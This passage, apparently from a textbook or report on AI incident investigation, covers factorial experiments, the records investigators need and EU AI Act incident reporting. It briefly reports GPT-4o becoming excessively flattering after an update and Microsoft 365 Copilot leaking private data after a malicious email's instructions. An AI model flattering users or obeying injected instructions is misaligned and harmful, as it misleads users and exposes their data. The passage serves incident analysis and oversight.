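A log of ordinary runs contains only the combinations of conditions that happened to occur. If operators give every unsolvable task a long budget, they cannot learn from the log how the system would have behaved on those tasks with a short one. An experiment can create the missing combination by giving some unsolvable tasks a short budget.

The simplest experiment changes one factor at a time, but its result depends on the starting conditions. Suppose engineers can switch the fault on and off in a test copy of the three-factor agent. If they start with a solvable task, a short budget and no fault, the agent fails only when they switch on the fault, so they would conclude that the task and the budget are harmless. If they start from a failed run with an unsolvable task, a long budget and no fault, they would find that changing either the task or the budget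 prevents the failure. But they would learn nothing about the fault, because the run fails with or without it.

A factorial experiment tests every combination of factor values. The three-factor agent has eight combinations, and testing them all reveals both ways it can fail. Every run also helps estimate the effect of every factor. But ten factors with two values each have 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs repeated runs because of random behaviour, so engineers often test a planned fraction of them.

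A fraction can mislead when factors cause failure together. The table divides the eight combinations of the three-factor example into two halves.

| Conditions present | Combinations tested | Combinations that fail | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd number | T; L; H; all three | H; all three | Only the fault matters |
| An even number | None; T and L; T and H; L and H | All except none | All three matter equally |

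Each half is a balanced experiment, but neither gives the right answer. An engineer who suspects an interaction should run the other half as well. OpenAI left a similar gap in its experiment after the Hugging Face attack, reporting results for only two of the four combinations of prompt and harness.

An interaction of this kind may have affected OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts how an update in April 2025 made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have contributed to the problem when combined. Testing each change separately would not have revealed such an effect.

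### What investigators need on record

Ezell and colleagues group the causes of agent incidents into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as a misleading web page, and cognitive errors such as overlooking an input. "Cognitive errors" refers to visible flaws in behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind. Ezell and colleagues also list the records investigators need to test each kind of cause.

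| Record | Examples | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, retrieved pages, written reasoning, actions, times | All three kinds of cause |
| System documentation and access | Model version, change logs, settings, access for reruns | Mainly system factors, and all three through reruns |
| Tool information | Tool versions, permissions, errors, state before and after use | Contextual factors |

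Researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the email's instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they say, investigators would need the full inputs, the model's written reasoning and documentation of Microsoft's defences.

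Ezell and colleagues based their proposed list on reasoning and did not test how much each record improves a diagnosis. The best evidence for part of the list comes from the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which saving agents' inputs made it easier to find the decisive step.

Logs can contain personal data, and complete records of every component take up storage. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports while developers keep complete ones for investigators who ask. They also recommend a default retention period that developers can extend after an incident. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and under that default the log of an incident discovered six weeks later would already be gone. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing.

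Trade secrets create a different problem, because an investigator may need a company's software or access to the model. Ezell and colleagues propose letting investigators work on the company's premises or through a restricted connection. This protects the secrets, but few outsiders can then check the conclusions.

We can roughly weigh these costs against the value of the information. In the server example, reading T and L is worth $345 after a failure, and 14.5% of runs fail. If the same decision arose after every failure, recording those two facts would be worth up to $50 per run, far more than it costs to store them. The same calculation could justify deleting sensitive records that would never change a decision.

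### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these providers a way to comply. Samwald, Bengio and Schaake were among the chairs of its working groups on safety and security. The code is voluntary, and providers may show compliance with the Act by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

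According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), providers that sign the code must report the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates follow every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The staged deadlines are sensible because a provider may have only associations to report at first and need weeks to run experiments.

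Ezell and colleagues, writing about the code's third draft, complained that the EU had not described how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information to use. Without that guidance, a provider could name one plausible cause and never test it against the alternatives. A more useful report would list the explanations that still fit the evidence and the observation that would best separate them.

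The duty also depends on records made before anyone knows there will be an incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes the European Commission's view that providers should track early signs continuously because these signs are often scattered and easily overwritten. The Commission also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make providers more willing to report.

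Enforcement of the EU AI Act began on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can now request technical documentation, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that some of these requests concerned safety, security and the monitoring of released models.

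In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A separate provision, Article 73, covers serious incidents involving AI systems in high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. As of January 2026, its guidelines were due to take effect that August, but the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It is unclear how much Article 73 requires in practice before those dates.

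Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidelines for assuming that one system causes each incident. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to one another and market prices collapsed within minutes. A report form with space for one faulty system would not suit that crash or an attack by hundreds of agents that shared their discoveries. Investigators of such incidents need records of the messages between systems, which may be spread across several companies.
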